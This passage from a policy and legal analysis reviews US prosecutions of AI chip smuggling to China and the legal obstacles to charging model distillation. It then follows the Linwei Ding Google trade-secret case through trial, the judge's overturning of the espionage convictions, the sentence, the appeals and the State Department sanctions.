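After Monaco left, the Department of Justice brought the AI cases her priority had called for, mainly over smuggling. In November 2025 its *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) announced charges against four people in the United States. They had allegedly used a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which never sold any real estate, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments, totaling 400 chips, got through. Agents stopped two more, which included newer and more powerful models.

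In the next, much larger case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Others in the network allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and described the goods as generic computer parts. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

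In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer, and two other men. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The men allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to fool auditors. Security cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers in preparation for a government inspection.

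If the charges are true, a senior executive deceived his own company's compliance staff, which exposes a weakness in Monaco's method of relying on companies to report suspicious business. An inspector who counts boxes in a warehouse can also miss a shipment that has already left. The $510 million from those few weeks is more than three times the value of all the chips in Hsu's plea.

Punishment may not deter many people either. Conspiring to break the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, but *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reported that a California court sentenced a defendant to a year and a day for conspiring to send AI chips to China.

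The policy had also become less clear. On December 8, 2025, the day the department announced the Houston case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, as The Wire China (2026) pointed out. Exporting the chips without a license remained a crime, but it is harder to persuade a company or a judge that a smuggled H200 endangers the country when the president is willing to approve other sales of the same chip.

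### Distillation

A Chinese company can also use distillation to learn from an American model without smuggling anything. The company sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. It doesn't need the American model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

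OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, but they were also best placed to see what was happening on their own systems.

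Monaco's reliance on existing law is harder to apply here, because it is not clear what crime distillation would be:

- **Trade secret law** protects weights that a company keeps to itself. The answers are different, because the company sells them to its customers, and the law generally lets people study a product they have bought to learn how it works. Prosecutors could point out that the theft statutes also cover secrets obtained by deception, but they would still have to identify the secret.
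- **Copyright** in the United States requires a human author, so most text written by a model falls outside it.
- **Export controls** on chips do not stop a user in China from reading an answer. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover ordinary answers, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.
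- **Contract law** is more promising, since the leading American developers forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. But a breach of contract is normally a matter for a private lawsuit, and a judgment against a company in China may be hard to collect.

Wire fraud may be the closest criminal charge against a distiller that uses fake accounts. Prosecutors charged Song with it for allegedly pretending to be someone else to get software. In a distillation case, they would have to prove that the deception was aimed at taking money or property, and the distiller could answer that it had paid for every response. Even if that argument failed, the people responsible would probably be in China, where prosecutors could not reach Song either.

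## The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked for Google, lived in California, where the Justice Department could reach him. When FBI agents searched his home on January 6, 2024, he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day. A jury later convicted him of stealing Google's trade secrets, and those convictions stand. The jury also found that he had intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or known that it would, but the judge ruled that the evidence could not support that finding.

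### What Ding took and what he wanted it for

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centers. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Google designs some of these chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and buys others, graphics processing units (GPUs), from another company. It puts the chips in custom machines, links the machines across many racks, and runs layers of software that let the chips communicate and divide the work.

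Ding copied documents about nearly every part of this system. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists internal specifications for the TPU, designs for the machines that hold the chips, and designs for the software that manages them. Other files described a Google network card that takes over communication tasks from a server's main processor. The charges concerned the equipment for training AI models, not the models themselves. This knowledge could still be very valuable in China, because a company that smuggles in thousands of chips must also make them work as one computer.

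Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google's system for catching such transfers did not detect the uploads. Prosecutors said at trial that they ran from May 2022 to April 2023. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer.

Published figures for what he took vary widely, mostly because they count different things:

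- **More than 500 files** comes from the first indictment, in March 2024. The second, in February 2025, raised the figure to more than 1,000, presumably because investigators had gone through more of his account.
- **1,255 documents**, or about 14,000 pages, was the government's later total for everything he transferred, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.
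- **105 documents** is the number that prosecutors said were trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported.
- **More than 2,000 pages** appears in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* and describes pages containing trade secrets. It is probably the length of those 105 documents, at about 20 pages each.

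Ding was also looking for work in China. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Beijing startup called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. He spent five months in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese program for startups. That November he gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for investment and pitched the company to investors in Beijing. A Zhisuan document from the same week mentioned Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

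Google first noticed Ding's uploads after he uploaded more files while in China on December 2, 2023. According to the indictment, he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement dated December 8 that he had destroyed all his copies. On three days that month, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if Ding was there. Ding downloaded the main collection less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, and therefore after he signed the statement.

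Google's investigators did not search Ding's network history and find the earlier uploads until around December 29, when the company learned of his pitch in Beijing. Ding was the kind of trusted insider that Monaco had warned about in 2012, and he had gone undetected for 19 months. Agents reached him before he left, but he had already been in China twice while the files were in an online account, so nobody can rule out that a copy stayed there.

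### Monaco's statement and the charges behind it

Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the first indictment in March 2024, the month after Monaco's Oxford speech. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Monaco said that Ding had stolen the files while secretly working for companies in China that were "seeking an edge in the AI technology race". She promised the department would pursue anyone trying to "siphon disruptive technologies – especially AI – for unlawful export". The Strike Force had coordinated the case, which gave Monaco an example of the AI enforcement she had just promised.

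Monaco's wording went somewhat beyond the charges. She spoke of global threats to national security and of unlawful export, but the indictment contained only four counts of trade secret theft, with no charge of economic espionage or an export offense. She was careful in describing Ding's employers, saying that he had worked for companies in China but not that he had worked for its government.

That accusation came on February 4, 2025, about two weeks after Monaco left office. A new indictment sorted the stolen material into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. Prosecutors may well have started preparing it before she left.

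The new indictment offered three main pieces of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government:

- In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited national policies encouraging Chinese AI.
- In December he prepared an application to a talent program in Shanghai, saying that his product would help China match the international level of computing power.
- A Zhisuan memo dated December 14 named government agencies and universities among the customers the company hoped to win.

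All three date from at least six months after the uploads that prosecutors described as the theft, so the weakness that later undid the espionage convictions was visible in the indictment.

### What the espionage law requires

Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts before trial. His lawyers argued that espionage required a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He held that intent or knowledge that the theft would benefit a foreign government was enough under the statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1831. The benefit need not be economic, and could be reputational, strategic or tactical.

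This broad reading of the law favored the prosecutors. Chhabria let the charges go ahead because the Zhisuan memo suggested that Ding wanted to provide services directly to public bodies. But he was less convinced by the theory that Ding wanted to help China by advancing its national AI goals. He wrote that it "seems dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the government, when he could simply have been taking an opportunity it offered. Prosecutors would have to prove a benefit to the Chinese state, not just to China as a country or to Ding himself.

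At Chatham House, Monaco had said that Chinese companies must share any advance with a military application. If that were literally true, a thief who knew it and took such technology to a Chinese company would know that the state would benefit, and almost every theft of this kind would be economic espionage. But as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* put it, "A commercial recipient in China is not the government of China", and Chhabria's reading requires evidence of what the particular defendant intended or knew.

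### The trial

The trial began in January 2026 and lasted 11 days. Much of the defense concerned whether Google had protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents. Some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already in public patents. The indictment, by contrast, alleged that Google limited access to employees whose jobs required it.

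His lawyers also denied that he had used the files. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," Grant Fondo told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors pointed to the timing of the uploads, saying that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors in China asked for more technical detail. Their experts testified that the files would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years.

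On the espionage counts, prosecutors said that Ding planned to benefit two bodies controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom chips. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him of all 14 counts on January 29. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

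Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. On June 29 Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and refused a new trial. He said there was "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" when Ding uploaded the files, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He left the espionage counts for a later ruling.

His main concern was the order of events:

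| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Ding uploads Google's files to his personal account |
| September to October 2023 | Evidence that he wants to work with Chinese state bodies |
| November 2023 | He circulates the presentation citing national AI policies |
| December 2023 | He applies to the talent program, a Zhisuan memo lists public bodies as possible customers, and he downloads the files |

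A thief commits economic espionage only if he has the required intent or knowledge when he steals. At a hearing in mid-2026, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. He did not think a reasonable jury could draw that inference beyond a reasonable doubt.

The prosecutors answered that Ding had one plan all along. Casey Boome argued that a jury could find that Ding thought of partnering with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022 and later carried out the idea. Molly Priedeman, another prosecutor, said that the uploads and the December download were different ways of committing a single crime, with the "same trade secrets, same scheme, same goal and continuing course of conduct". If she was right, the theft was still going on when Ding was courting the Chinese state, so there was no gap in time between the two.

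Chhabria thought the theft was complete by April 2023, and said the government had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft. This seems to have been an avoidable mistake. The espionage statute covers downloading a secret without authorization as well as uploading it, so prosecutors could have built their case on the December download, for which they had much better evidence of what Ding wanted. Fondo told the judge that prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences" at trial.

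On August 20, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, ruling that the evidence could not support the jury's verdict. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons, which went beyond timing. He saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. In his view, even the evidence from late 2023 suggested only that Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

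The argument about timing is strong, since a plan that Ding formed in the autumn cannot show why he copied files the year before. The argument about money is easier to dispute. Someone who sells a government a supercomputer usually expects it to be useful to the buyer, and the statute covers a thief who knows that a government will benefit, even if he only wants to be paid. Chhabria had accepted before trial that a plan to serve public bodies could be enough, but he was then deciding only whether the prosecutors' allegations, if true, would amount to the crime. After the trial he had to decide whether a rational jury could find them proved.

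### The sentence

Ding faced up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine on each of the seven theft counts. On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google's losses of nearly $190,000, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller reports that he was also fined $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

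The sentence is almost the same as the year and a day that another California court gave a defendant for conspiring to send AI chips to China. It is much shorter than the sentence given to Chenguang Gong, the engineer from the Strike Force's first year of cases. Gong received 46 months, a $100,000 fine and an order to repay $77,408, according to the Justice Department. He had pleaded guilty to a single count, which would normally have reduced his sentence somewhat.

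The loss of the espionage counts cannot explain the difference between the two sentences, because Gong was also convicted of theft. A likelier reason is that Gong's files described technology that the United States government uses to detect nuclear missile launches and to protect fighter planes from heat-seeking missiles. Ding's files came from a commercial data center, and their military value was less direct. Monaco regarded AI as a national security technology in its own right, but the two cases suggest that a thief may still get a much longer sentence for taking missile sensor technology.

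### Appeals and sanctions

Both sides have appealed. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October 2026 that Ding was challenging his conviction. The Justice Department is trying to restore the espionage verdicts, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Prosecutors usually cannot appeal an acquittal, but they can when a judge overrules a guilty verdict, because a higher court can reinstate the verdict without a second trial.

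In such an appeal, the court must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the jury's verdict, which helps the government in one respect, although The Next Web described the standard as demanding for the government. The prosecutors' bigger difficulty will probably be what they told the jury about the December download. If they win, the trial court will have to sentence Ding again, with the more serious crime included.

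Meanwhile, on October 19, 2026, the Trump administration's State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two venture funds that MiraclePlus manages, and a company that one of the funds owns. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had supported it with money or in other ways.

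The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explained that the government had first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies. The act applies to foreigners who engage in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. Officials therefore did not have to show that the Chinese government was involved, which the prosecutors had failed to prove.

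These sanctions are fairly mild. They forbid Americans to invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, but they do not freeze the entities' assets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reported that Americans have until January 19, 2027, to wind down some existing dealings. The measures may matter little to Zhisuan, a young company whose founder has been convicted of theft. MiraclePlus has more to lose because it backs many Chinese startups, and the sanctions give other investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

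This was close to Monaco's all-tools approach, since the State Department based its action on an investigation by the Justice Department and the FBI. According to IANS's summary, the State Department said Ding had stolen the files to benefit himself and Chinese technology companies. This closely matches what Chhabria had upheld, although the Justice Department was still arguing in its appeal that the theft was also meant to benefit the Chinese government.

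The next day, China's commerce ministry declared its "firm opposition", said the sanctions seriously harmed the rights of Chinese businesses, and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It also said China's achievements in AI came from long investment in research and had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets. Ding's case is poor evidence against that last claim, because prosecutors proved he took Google's designs but did not show that anyone in China had built anything with them.
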